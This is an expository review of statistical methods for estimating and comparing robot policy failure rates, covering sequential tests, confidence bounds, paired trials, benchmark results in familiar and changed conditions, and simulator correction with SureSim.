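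In one experiment, a pair of robot arms folded a towel using an early and a late version of the same policy. The early version succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the late version in 92%. The sequential test STEP would have detected the difference after 19 trials of each version, or after 23 if the experimenter had allowed for up to 500. In another experiment, a single policy cleaned up a spill in 80% of trials with the familiar towel and mug but only 28% with new ones, and STEP needed 8 to 13 trials per condition to detect the difference. Snyder and colleagues report that STEP uses up to 32% fewer trials than other valid sequential tests.

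Sequential testing saves far fewer trials when the difference in success rates is small. In another experiment, an open-source policy, Octo, tried to put a carrot on a plate. It succeeded in 68 of 100 trials when there was a 20% chance of other objects on the counter, and in 59 of 100 when the chance was 40%. STEP did not detect a difference between the two conditions. This doesn't show that clutter is harmless, because if these were the true rates, the experimenters would have needed to allow for about 500 trials per condition to detect the difference.

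### Using partial credit

STEP only counts successes and failures. If one policy completes five of six steps and the other never moves, both trials count as failures, and the pair provides no evidence about which policy is better. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called N-SCORE that uses progress scores between 0 and 1.

N-SCORE keeps a running total of evidence, *X*, that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the experimenter multiplies it by

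1 + ξ(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

where *r*₁ is the new policy's score, *r*₀ is the old policy's score, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that an algorithm sets before the pair runs. If the new policy is no better, *X* does not grow on average, however the algorithm sets ξ. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that *X* ever reaches 20 to one in 20. The experimenter can therefore stop as soon as *X* reaches 20 and conclude that the new policy is better, with at most a 5% risk of a false positive. With ξ = 0.5 and scores of 0.9 against 0.4, each pair multiplies *X* by 1.25, and 14 such pairs in a row are enough.

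Snyder and colleagues replayed the Toyota team's results on five long real-world tasks, where a fixed design had used 500 trials. STEP would have needed 376 trials and N-SCORE 286, which is 43% fewer than the fixed design. The paper's headline reduction of 70% comes from simulated tasks. An older sequential method needed only 260 real trials when it used the same progress scores, so the reduction on these tasks came from the partial credit in the scores rather than from N-SCORE itself. N-SCORE did better on a larger set of real-world trials. It separated four policies with 1,419 trials, while the older method used 1,881 and still could not separate two of them.

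Partial credit can also rank policies differently from the strict success rate. A policy that completes four of five steps in every trial, but never the fifth, has an average score of 0.8, while one that completes all five in 70% of trials and none in the rest averages 0.7. N-SCORE would eventually favour the first policy even though it never finishes the task, so users also need the strict success rate.

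### Bounds for a new environment

A buyer may only need to know whether one policy is good enough for a particular place. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) calculate a lower confidence bound on the policy's success rate in that place. Subtracting this bound from 1 gives an upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

A robot policy had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, on a table with nothing else on it. In tests with another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50 trials. With other objects in view but no other red ones, it succeeded in 38 of 50. The lower bounds on its success rate, at 95% confidence, were 3.5% and 64.1%. In the second setting, the failure rate is therefore at most 35.9% at that confidence. A buyer who wants that confidence could accept the policy for that setting if they need 60% success, but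 not if they need 70%, even though it succeeded in 76% of the trials.

The Clopper-Pearson method can also produce such a bound, but it is slightly lower than necessary because the number of successes is always whole. Vincent and colleagues correct this by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count. The resulting bound holds with exactly the stated confidence and is as tight as possible, although two teams with the same 38 successes can get slightly different bounds. With 50 trials, the bound is on average at most 11.8 percentage points below the true success rate.

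They checked the method on five simulated tasks with altered colours of objects or surroundings. For each task they calculated 100 bounds, each from 40 trials, and compared them with the success rate over 1,000 trials. The bounds held in 90 to 97% of cases. The raw success rates were too optimistic about half the time, as expected from an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low.

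A bound like this applies only to the environment where the trials took place, so the 64.1% no longer applies if someone puts a red mug on the ice-pouring table.

### The Toyota team's protocol

The Toyota team's experiment is a good example of how to run the trials. The team tested whether it helps to train a policy on about 1,700 hours of varied robot data before fine-tuning it on a single task. They ran 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and over 47,000 simulated trials.

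The team grouped the real-world trials into bundles. In each bundle, every policy attempted the same starting arrangement of objects once, in random order. Between attempts, the operator restored the arrangement by matching the live camera view to an overlaid picture. The operator did not know which policy was running. Changes in daylight and the operator's expectations should therefore have affected all policies about equally.

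The team report Bayesian posteriors instead of confidence intervals. A posterior is the probability distribution of the failure rate, given the trials and a starting assumption called a prior. The team's prior is that all rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the posterior is a Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1) distribution, whose mean is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For 5 failures in 50 trials, the mean is 11.5%, and the failure rate has a 95% probability of being between about 4% and 21%.

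A posterior directly gives the probability that a failure rate is between 5% and 15%. With this prior, that probability is about 54% after 2 failures in 20 trials and about 90% after 10 in 100. Someone who already had good reason to think that most robots fail more than 15% of the time would use a different prior and get lower probabilities.

In simulation, the advantage of the broad training was clearer under unfamiliar conditions. The Toyota team tested 16 tasks that were also part of the broad training. The fine-tuned policies were significantly better than policies trained from scratch on 3 of these tasks in normal conditions, and on 10 when the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. Without fine-tuning, the broadly trained policy was better on only 3 tasks in normal conditions and 4 in changed ones. The pattern was less clear on real robots, where the fine-tuned policies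 were significantly better in two of three comparisons in normal conditions and two of five in changed ones.

The team aimed for success rates near 50%, so we can infer little about deployment from the absolute rates. They also chose the changes in conditions partly for convenience and avoided those that would make many trials fail. This was sensible for a comparison, but their failure rates under these changes may be lower than the rates under changes that nobody selected.

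The posteriors also apply only to the policies tested. Training involves randomness, so a second policy trained on the same data could have a different failure rate. The team did not measure this variation because doing so would have been very expensive.

### What breaks the binomial model

The calculations so far assume independent trials with a constant failure rate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two policies each fold a shirt five times from each of five starting arrangements. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Another trial from an arrangement where a policy always succeeds tells us very little about how the policy would do with other shirts.

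Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. With *m* trials per arrangement and a correlation of ρ between outcomes from the same arrangement, *n* trials are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, then 100 trials made up of 10 arrangements repeated 10 times are worth only about 18. Ten failures would then leave an interval closer to the 1% to 32% for 20 trials than to the 5% to 18% for 100.

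The correlation matters only for conclusions about other arrangements. If the café robot will face only the same five arrangements, equally often, repeating them is a good test. The towel-folding trials repeated five arrangements ten times each, so STEP's quick decision shows that the later version is better on those five, but it is weaker evidence about towels in general.

The failure rate can also change during the experiment. Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested one of the shirt-folding policies from four of the same arrangements after reorganising their lab. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials before and now succeeded in none of 8. If its success rate were still 65%, the chance of eight failures would be about one in 4,400. They could detect the change because they had kept the arrangements the same. Vincent and colleagues warn against letting the lighting change between trials, because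 sunset can have a similar effect on a policy that depends on camera images.

Operators can affect the results without meaning to. Someone who has spent weeks demonstrating a task knows where to put a mug so that the robot will succeed, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that somebody else run the trials. An operator might also keep running trials until the results look good. To prevent this, Vincent and colleagues advise writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the experiment begins.

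Tuning a policy on the test scenes makes its measured failure rate too low. Suppose a developer saves ten versions of a policy during training, each with a true failure rate of 30%, and runs each one 20 times. By luck, the version with the fewest failures will fail only about 15% of its trials on average, half its true rate. New trials of that version would correct this. They should also use new scenes, because the developer may have adjusted the policy to suit the old ones.

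Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. The Toyota team limited the false positive rate to 5% within each task, but not across tasks. If two kinds of policy were equally good on 16 tasks and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive could be up to 56%. One or two significant differences would therefore be weak evidence. Ten out of 16 would be extremely unlikely by chance, so this problem doesn't undermine the team's main finding under changed conditions.

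More trials don't help if the tested conditions differ from those in use. In the café, the arm fails on 2% of white mugs on a counter but on 11.4% of all mugs. If its maker tests it on 1,000 white mugs on a counter and sees 20 failures, the 95% interval is 1.2% to 3.1%. This estimate is precise for those conditions, but the café's overall failure rate is nearly four times the upper end of the interval.

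### Choosing which trials to run

If physical trials are expensive, it makes sense to run them where they are most informative. Of the café's mugs, 70% are white and on a counter, 20% are glass and 10% hang from hooks. The robot's failure rates on these groups are 2%, 20% and 60%. Trials with white mugs nearly always succeed, so each one adds little information. A tester who roughly knew these rates would get the most precise overall estimate from 100 trials by using about 43 white mugs, 35 glass ones and 22 on hooks. About 51 trials divided in these proportions would give as precise an estimate as 100 with randomly chosen mugs.

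The robot would fail about 21 of the 100 selected trials, because the test has so many difficult mugs. The tester must therefore weight the three rates by the café's mix, which gives 11.4% again.

Testers rarely know the rates in advance, so researchers have proposed active methods, in which an algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next policy and task to test. These methods can find weaknesses quickly, but each choice depends on earlier outcomes, which the Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't account for. Snyder and colleagues say that current active methods don't provide rigorous guarantees for comparisons, particularly with few trials. One solution is to look for weaknesses with an active method, then estimate the failure rate from a separate set of randomly chosen trials.

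### What to report

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that every paper state the number of trials under each condition, since the same percentage could come from 10 trials or 1,000. In their pancake experiment, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. Under a uniform prior, the second policy still has an 11% probability of being the better one. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, that probability would be close to zero.

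They also ask for the exact success criterion, the starting conditions, the dates of the trials, and whether experimenters alternated between policies or tested them in separate sessions. Papers should say whether the starting conditions were meant to resemble the training data or differ from them. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a published failure rate is an OOD failure rate.

Finally, they want a description of how the robot failed. They tested two policies on putting an energy bar on a tray, and the policies succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. In six of its seven failures, one policy failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early. The other picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. The success rates are almost the same, but a developer would need to fix different things, and a user might mind one kind of failure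 much more than the other.

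## Failure rates measured in familiar and in changed conditions

Published failure rates for robots run from under 1% to over 90%, and much of the difference comes from the tasks and conditions. Versions of the π0.5 policy failed in 7% of trials on one simulated benchmark and 93% on another. Most of the lowest rates come from companies describing their own robots doing one narrow job, often without saying how many trials they ran.

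### Narrow jobs in familiar conditions

The most reliable robots that handle objects work in warehouses. Rivière and Denain, in their February 2026 review for the research organisation Epoch AI, put the success rate of such deployments at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. They base this on interviews with roboticists and give no trial counts, so we can't calculate a confidence interval. A robot that moves 5,000 items a day would fail on 50 at a 99% success rate and on 5 at 99.9%.

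Although these robots handle thousands of kinds of object, the owner can design the building around the robot and keep it the same from day to day. Amazon's Vulcan works in an area without people. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes from containers, is autonomous only while it unloads, and an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

Companies that make laundry robots publish more numbers. DYNA Robotics says its robot folded more than 850 napkins in a continuous 24-hour run without intervention, and succeeded 99.4% of the time. That implies about five failures, and a 95% interval of 0.2% to 1.4% for the failure rate. The interval applies to one robot folding one kind of item, and it would be wider if the failures came in clusters. The company behind Memo makes a similar claim for folding clothes.

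DYNA also has by far the largest sample. Its robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. The other 1% is about 2,000 towels, or 22 a day. That 1% isn't quite a failure rate, because it may not count the times when a worker had to help the robot.

Physical Intelligence reports that its robot succeeds 95% of the time on T-shirts and shorts but 75% of the time on harder garments such as jeans, a fivefold increase in the failure rate. Epoch AI gives no trial count for either figure. If the figure for T-shirts and shorts came from 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be 0.1% to 25%. With 200 trials, it would be 2.4% to 9.0%.

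The same company's result of about 52% on Holson's everyday challenges (the "Robot Olympics") doesn't mainly reflect unfamiliar conditions, because the company collected up to nine hours of new data for most of the tasks. One robot also turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which Rivière and Denain take as a sign that it had trained on those particular locks. A robot can therefore fail about half the time even when it has practised the task on the objects in the test.

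Other makers' figures vary just as much. The battery company CATL claims 99% success for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs, Figure claims 95% for an hour-long package-sorting demonstration, and a ByteDance policy threads shoelaces through eyelets 83% of the time. None of these demonstrations included new kinds of package or shoe. Physical Intelligence, however, had a policy fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. It also had π0.5 tidy bedrooms in homes absent from the training data, where the robot often failed at the first try.

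### Short and long tasks

Academic benchmarks make the effect of task length on failure easier to see, since they publish counts and often test several policies in the same way. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* first ran 17 policies on eight unmodified simulated tabletop tasks from LIBERO. Failure rates ranged from 1.5% for LingBot-VA to 36.2% for π0, an older model related to π0.5. Five policies failed less than 5% of the time, nine failed 5% to 15% of the time, and three failed more than 15% of the time.

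Household tasks with several stages are much harder, even for a policy that has trained on them. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to disturb a robot during simulated kitchen tasks, so they first looked for tasks it could do undisturbed. They ran Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 on 16 candidate tasks it had trained on. Each task got 10 trials, or 20 if the policy succeeded more than three times in the first 10.

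The average failure rate over the 16 tasks was about 60%. The policy never fetched the toast or set up the cutting station, and it failed to load the dishwasher in 11 of 20 trials. It did best at stacking bowls in a cabinet, failing in 4 of 20 trials. Two other policies with versions for the same simulator, SmolVLA and π0, did far worse, with one and two successes in 40 trials.

Much of this could come from modest failure rates at each stage. For example, Wang and colleagues divide pre-soaking a pan into three milestones, and GR00T completed it in 15 of 20 trials. If each milestone was equally hard, the policy reached each one about 91% of the time, because 0.91³ ≈ 0.75. The resulting 9% failure rate per stage is similar to many policies' failure rate on a whole LIBERO task.

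One policy's failure rates on two simulated benchmarks differ even more. In *Beyond Data Scaling*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the policy, VLAct, and tested it on RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 tasks for two-armed robots. It failed in 7.5% of trials, with 100 trials per task. On RoboDojo, which has 42 tasks with 50 trials each, it failed in 92.4%. It still ranked sixth of 35 policies by success rate on RoboDojo's leaderboard of 24 August 2026, where the best policy failed in 80.7% of trials.

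Length explains only part of this difference. RoboDojo also tests precision and memory, and it uses a robot that was not part of VLAct's broad training. On the benchmark's long tasks, the best policy failed in about 68% of trials, which is lower than the best overall failure rate. The policies also made little progress in the trials they failed. The overall leader had an average partial-credit score of 24.9 out of 100 and a strict success rate of 19.3%. If successes count as 100, its failed trials averaged about 7 points.

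### New objects on physical robots

Few researchers have compared familiar and changed conditions on real robots, because simulated trials are cheap. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a real-robot test that other laboratories can copy for about $1,050. A small robot arm works inside a photographer's light box, which keeps the lighting constant, and an operator positions the objects using a camera overlay like the Toyota team's.

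Seven policies were trained or fine-tuned on the same 500 demonstrations of ten tasks. Each policy attempted every task five times in familiar conditions and eight of the tasks five times in changed conditions. In one task, the robot was trained to put bread on a red or blue plate, and the changed version used a yellow plate. In another, it was trained to lift a bowl one or three times, and the changed version required two, four or five lifts.

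The best policy, π0.5, failed in 46% of all familiar trials and 65% of changed ones, but two of the familiar tasks had no changed version. On the eight tasks that had both, it failed in 18 of 40 familiar trials (45%, interval 29% to 62%) and 26 of 40 changed ones (65%, interval 48% to 79%). If the changes had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear in about one experiment in ten.

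The kind of change probably mattered more than whether anything changed. On the tasks where Huang and colleagues mainly changed the objects, three pretrained policies (SmolVLA, π0 and π0.5) together succeeded in 36 of 75 trials in familiar conditions and 34 of 75 with the new objects. On the three counting tasks, their successes fell from 10 of 45 trials to 4 of 45. The policies seemed not to track how many times they had repeated an action, and would keep shaking the pepper without ever putting it down. The change worsened a weakness they already had in familiar conditions.

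Someone with no experience of the test then built a copy at another location. On five familiar tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 18 of 25 trials on the original and 17 of 25 on the copy. On three changed tasks, it succeeded in 11 of 15 trials on the original and 10 of 15 on the copy. This is encouraging for comparing results between laboratories. However, Huang and colleagues picked tasks with high success rates, and a moderate difference could easily be missed in so few trials.

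Yang and colleagues report much lower failure rates for VLAct on a larger, more expensive arm. In familiar conditions, it failed in 3 of 40 trials (7.5%, with an interval of 1.6% to 20.4%) across four short tasks, such as pressing a button and stacking cubes. With new objects, it failed 10% of the time both when taking an object out of a pot and when putting one in a cup.

The number of trials with new objects is a little unclear. Yang and colleagues describe ten trials per evaluation, but their comparison policy scored 73.3% and 65.0%, which are impossible with ten pass-or-fail trials. Those scores would fit 30 trials of one task and 20 of the other, so the team may have run ten trials per object. VLAct would then have failed 5 of 50 trials, with an interval of 3% to 22% for its failure rate.

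This is the best evidence here that a physical robot can fail only about 10% of the time with unfamiliar objects. But the researchers were testing their own policy, and only the objects were new. VLAct also failed in 28% of trials on familiar tasks that needed two arms.

New objects can have a far larger effect. The spill-cleaning policy in Snyder and colleagues' experiment failed more than three times as often with a new towel and mug. So a buyer who knows only that a robot will encounter new objects can't tell whether failures will increase slightly or greatly.

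### Changing one thing at a time

If a robot fails more often in a second set of trials, the change in conditions may be responsible, or the second set may simply have had harder starting positions. Wang and colleagues remove the second explanation by running trials in matched pairs:

1. They choose a starting state, which fixes the task, the instruction, the kitchen and the position of every object.
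2. They run the policy from that state with a fixed random seed, the number that determines its random choices.
3. They restore the same state and seed, make one change, such as turning the camera, and run the policy again.
4. They compare the two outcomes.

GR00T generates its movements partly at random, so without a shared seed, two runs from the same state can differ even if nothing in the kitchen has changed.

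Each pair has one of four outcomes, and only two of them affect the measured drop. If *N*₁ pairs go from success to failure, *N*₂ go from failure to success, and there are *N* pairs in all, the drop in the success rate is

(*N*₁ − *N*₂) / *N*

Wang and colleagues tested GR00T on the four kitchen tasks it had completed in at least 12 of 20 undisturbed trials. They used 20 starting states per task and four kinds of change, each at three strengths, for a total of 1,040 trials including the undisturbed ones. GR00T failed in 21 of the 80 undisturbed trials, or 26%. The table gives the increase in its failure rate in percentage points.

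| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light dimmed to 80%, 60% or 40% | 1.3 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| External camera turned by up to 2°, 6° or 10° | 0 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| Robot's starting position shifted, typically by 2, 5 or 10 cm, and its base turned | 7.5 | 15.0 | 26.3 |
| Camera images blurred | 18.8 | 51.3 | 73.8 |

The policy failed every trial under the strongest blur. Dimming the light to 40% barely changed the failure rate, but turning one camera by a few degrees raised it from 26% to 45%. Yang and colleagues report a similar contrast on LIBERO-Plus, another altered version of LIBERO, where VLAct failed in 3.3% of trials with changed lighting and 26.1% with changed camera views.

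For the medium camera change, 21 pairs went from success to failure and 6 went from failure to success. The interval for the increase in failure rate is about 7 to 31 percentage points. Separate trials with the same failure rates would have given about 4 to 33 points, so pairing narrowed the interval as much as running nearly 50% more trials would have. Even with pairing, chance may well explain why the strong camera change caused four fewer net failures than the medium one.

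The mild camera change left the failure rate the same because four trials switched from success to failure and four switched the other way. These eight switches may not all be systematic effects of the camera change, since a tiny difference in the images can send the robot along another path, much as a new random seed can. Running pairs of undisturbed trials with different seeds would show how often outcomes switch without a camera change.

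The drops in success rate may also be slightly too large. GR00T succeeded in 59 of the 80 undisturbed trials, the same total as on these four tasks when Wang and colleagues selected them. If these were the same trials, some tasks may have qualified partly through luck, which would make the undisturbed success rate slightly too high.

Pairing also helps show where in the task the robot fails. The medium camera turn and the mild blur each raised the failure rate by 18.8 points. Among the trials that newly failed, 4 of 21 ended before the first milestone with the turned camera and 8 of 22 with the blur. These counts are too small to establish a difference, but failures clearly came earlier as blur increased. At the strongest level, all 59 newly failed trials ended before the first milestone. A robot that can't find the pan probably wastes some time, while one that fails later may already be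 holding something breakable.

### Wider changes in simulation

A new kitchen differs from the training scenes in many ways, and the largest benchmarks test dozens of kinds of change. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the policies' average failure rates ranged from 29% to 66% for changes present from the start of the trial and from 18% to 65% for changes made during it. MolmoAct2, the policy with the 29% rate, failed in only 2.8% of unaltered trials.

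Individual kinds of change were often much easier or harder than average. Cosmos Policy failed in 10.7% of trials with changed surroundings, such as a different scene layout. One change to how the robot's actions were executed raised the failure rate of nine of the 17 policies to 100%.

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye et al., 2026) tested 12 released policies on new tasks in both the familiar and unfamiliar conditions, using 270 scenarios with 50 trials per scenario. The familiar scenarios are new combinations within the range of objects, layouts and instructions that LIBERO's training data cover. The unfamiliar ones go outside that range, for instance with new kinds of object or new sequences of actions. On average, the policies failed in 67% of familiar trials and 93% of unfamiliar ones. The best policy, π0.5, failed in 36% and 55%.

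SimpleVLA-RL has a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO itself but succeeded in only 8% of trials in *VLA-GAUGE*, so a high LIBERO score can be a poor guide to performance in other tests. The model's slowness may explain part of the difference, because Xiao and colleagues set the time limit at 1.1 times the average number of steps a human operator needed.

Policies do even worse when several conditions change at once. On a 100-point scale for how much of its usual performance a policy keeps, the average was 16.5 when the changes came from one category, such as vision, and 2.9 when they came from three. Xiao and colleagues selected settings that had badly affected two reference policies, so these conditions are not typical, but the results suggest that testing one change at a time can make a robot look too reliable.

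High failure rates in unfamiliar conditions can also fall quickly with the right data. Xiao and colleagues took scenarios on which all 12 policies always failed, collected new demonstrations for some of them and fine-tuned π0.5 on these demonstrations. Its score on six similar held-out scenarios rose by 72 points. Six scenarios is a very small sample, and conditions similar to the new demonstrations are no longer fully out of distribution. Still, a robot's owner may be able to fix a frequent failure this way once someone has noticed it.

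*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5 with the smaller policy ACT on 28 simulated tasks, with 200 trials for each combination of task and change. When nothing had changed, ACT failed in 71% of one-armed and 56% of two-armed trials, and π0.5 failed in 79% and 87%. Although ACT failed less often in these familiar conditions, changes to colours, lighting, backgrounds and the camera reduced its success rate by about three to four times as much as π0.5's. π0.5 may have been less affected because it had trained on many images from the web.

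New wording had the opposite effect. When Morgan and colleagues rephrased the instruction without changing its meaning, π0.5's success rate on the two-armed tasks fell 64% from its usual level, while ACT's hardly changed. They suspect that ACT ignores the instruction. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, however, rewording did not change π0.5's failure rate. A policy's reputation for understanding language is therefore a poor guide to its failure rate after fine-tuning for a particular job.

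Conditions that differ from those in training can even help. In *Colosseum V2*, making objects larger often left the success rate unchanged or raised it. A bigger banana, for example, was easier to scoop up.

Morgan and colleagues also checked whether their simulated results matched those from a real robot. They trained ACT on 60 demonstrations for each of five one-armed tasks and ran 20 physical trials of each task under each of seven conditions, 700 trials in all. A straight line fitted to the simulated and real success rates explained about half of the variation across the 35 combinations of task and condition (*R*² = 0.49). On that line, a real success rate of 50% corresponds to a simulated rate of 58%.

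Simulation was better at predicting the relative effect of a change. When Morgan and colleagues divided each success rate by the rate in unaltered conditions, the simulated and real values differed by an average of 12 percentage points. Some disagreement is unavoidable with 20 physical trials per combination, because a success rate near 50% then has a standard error of about 11 points. The comparison covered only one policy, so it is weak evidence about how well the other simulated rates reported here would match physical ones.

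### How the results compare with 5 to 15%

None of these studies measured 5 to 15% as a general failure rate for physical robots. It is a round figure that can only be compared with results for particular tasks. The table groups these results by measured rate, although several intervals extend beyond the result's group.

| Group | Robot or policy and task | Conditions | Failure rate (95% interval) | Evidence |
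|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Warehouse picking | Familiar | Under 1% | Interviews, Epoch AI |
| Below 5% | DYNA, napkins | Familiar | 0.6% (0.2% to 1.4%) | Company claim, about 850 attempts |
| Below 5% | Five of 17 policies, short tasks | Familiar | 1.5% to 2.9% across policies | Academic simulation, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* |
| 5–15% | Physical Intelligence, T-shirts and shorts | Familiar | 5% | Company claim, no count |
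| 5–15% | Nine of 17 policies, short tasks | Familiar | 5.0% to 12.1% across policies | Academic simulation, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* |
| 5–15% | VLAct, four short tasks | Familiar | 7.5% (1.6% to 20.4%) | Developers' own physical test, 40 trials, Yang and colleagues |
| 5–15% | VLAct, two short tasks | New objects | 10% (about 3% to 22%) | Developers' own physical test, probably 50 trials, Yang and colleagues |
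| Above 15% | Physical Intelligence, jeans and similar | Familiar | 25% | Company claim, no count |
| Above 15% | Physical Intelligence, everyday challenges | Mostly familiar | About 48% | Company claim, no count |
| Above 15% | GR00T, four kitchen tasks | Familiar | 26% (17% to 37%) | Academic simulation, 80 trials, Wang and colleagues |
| Above 15% | GR00T, the same tasks | Camera turned by up to 6° | 45% (34% to 57%) | Academic simulation, 80 trials, Wang and colleagues |
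| Above 15% | π0.5, eight tabletop tasks | Familiar | 45% (29% to 62%) | Academic physical test, 40 trials, Huang and colleagues |
| Above 15% | π0.5, the same tasks | New objects or counts | 65% (48% to 79%) | Academic physical test, 40 trials, Huang and colleagues |
| Above 15% | All 17 policies, short tasks | Changed from the start | 29% to 66% across policies | Academic simulation, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* |
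| Above 15% | π0.5, new scenarios | Familiar range | 36% | Academic simulation, 50 trials per scenario, Xiao and colleagues |
| Above 15% | π0.5, new scenarios | Outside that range | 55% | Academic simulation, 50 trials per scenario, Xiao and colleagues |
| Above 15% | ACT, two-armed tasks | Familiar | 56% | Academic simulation, 200 trials per task, Morgan and colleagues |

Failure rates between 5% and 15% mostly come from short tasks in familiar conditions. Robots that repeat one simple job can fail less than 5% of the time, while long or delicate tasks often fail more than 15% of the time, even when the robot has trained on them. In unfamiliar conditions, the better results, such as VLAct's with new objects, fall between 5% and 15%, and most others are higher.

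There is still little evidence from physical robots in unfamiliar conditions. The measured failure rates include the 10% and 65% in the table, 72% for the spill-cleaning policy, and 24% or 92% for the ice-pouring policy, depending on whether another red object was in view. Only one of these five rates lies between 5% and 15%, but they aren't a representative sample of robots or workplaces. Some researchers choose tasks that policies fail about half the time, and companies have a reason to publish their best results.

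## Estimating failures with simulators and prediction

Simulated trials run fast enough to cover far more conditions than physical ones. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) ran 30,000 of them in under 14 hours on one computer. If a robot fails 8% of 2,000 simulated trials, the 95% interval for its failure rate in the simulator is only about 2.4 percentage points wide. However, its real failure rate can lie well outside that interval.

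Simulators get lighting and surface textures slightly wrong, and they only approximate friction and contact. Learned policies can be sensitive to all of these. Simulator estimates can err in either direction. *Colosseum V2*'s simulator tended to overestimate a real arm's performance, while some of the simulators below underestimated real performance.

Results can differ greatly even between two simulators. Kim fine-tuned Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 on one part of LIBERO, where it succeeded in 97.65% of trials. The same policy failed in all 68 industrial scenarios of ROBOGATE, which uses a different simulator. Kim, whose company develops ROBOGATE, attributes the failures to the change of simulator. But the objects, layouts and cameras also changed, and Kim's set-up scaled every model's movements by the same fixed amounts. Tai's replays showed that the wrong scaling alone can ruin a policy. A scripted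 controller completed all 68 scenarios, which shows they were possible but doesn't rule out a scaling problem in the learned policies.

### Ranking policies and predicting their rates

Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 60% of real trials, but a simulator estimates their success rates at 60%, 50% and 30%. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, so a developer could use it to choose the best one, but a café owner relying on it would expect that policy to fail 40% of the time instead of 10%.

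Researchers often judge simulators by two statistics that this error doesn't affect. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the simulated and real rates follow a straight line, and here it is a perfect 1. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders policies. It is calculated by finding, for each policy, the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, then averaging over all policies. Here the MMRV is a perfect 0. If the simulator had swapped the top two policies, it would be (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.07.

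*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) lists correct ranking and calibrated values as separate requirements for a model that evaluates policies. Estimating a failure rate requires calibrated values.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces SureSim, a method that corrects a simulator with a small number of physical trials. SureSim is a form of prediction-powered inference, which statisticians developed to combine many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements.

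Let *Y*(*x*) be the robot's real score in scene *x*, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let *f*(*x*) be its score in a simulated copy of the same scene. If the scenes come from a distribution *Q*, the real success rate is

E[*Y*] = E[*f*] + E[*Y* − *f*]

This is true of any simulator, however bad, because the two *f* terms cancel. Simulation alone can estimate the first term, from as many scenes as the experimenter likes. The second term is the simulator's average error, and estimating it takes paired scenes, which the robot attempts both in simulation and in reality. With *N* simulated scenes and *n* paired ones, the corrected estimate is

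(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))

A simulator that is always 20 points too pessimistic does no harm, because the second term adds the 20 points back. The standard error is approximately

√(Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*)

More simulation shrinks only the first part. The second depends on how consistently the simulator is wrong from scene to scene. (SureSim's main version also includes the paired scenes in the first average, which makes little difference when *N* is much larger than *n*.)

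Suppose a simulator gives a policy 92% success on 2,000 scenes. An experimenter then runs 100 paired scenes, with these results:

| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 81 | 10 | 91 |
| Simulated failure | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The simulator's success rate was 8 percentage points too high on the paired scenes, so the corrected success rate is 92% − 8% = 84%. This doubles the estimated failure rate from 8% to 16%.

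The gain in precision is much smaller. The estimate from the 100 physical trials alone has a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17/100), or 3.8 percentage points. For the corrected estimate, the difference *Y* − *f* is −1 in ten scenes, +1 in two and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.12 − 0.08² ≈ 0.114. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08/2,000 + 0.114/100), or 3.4 points. About 120 physical trials without a simulator would have given the same standard error.

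The gain is small because the simulator is poor at predicting which scenes will fail. If ρ is the correlation between simulated and real scores over the paired scenes,

Var(*Y* − *f*) = Var(*Y*) + Var(*f*) − 2ρ√(Var(*Y*) Var(*f*))

When simulated and real scores have equal variance, the correction improves on physical trials alone only if ρ is above 0.5. With unlimited simulation, it halves the number of physical trials needed at ρ = 0.75 and cuts it to a quarter at about 0.88. In the example, ρ is 0.51, and the correction helps somewhat, mainly because the simulated scores vary less than the real ones. If the robot had instead succeeded in 83% of simulated scenes, and the simulated and real outcomes had differed in only four of the 100 physical trials, two each way, ρ would be 0.86. The standard error would be about 2.2 points, about the same as with 300 physical trials alone.

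### SureSim on a real arm

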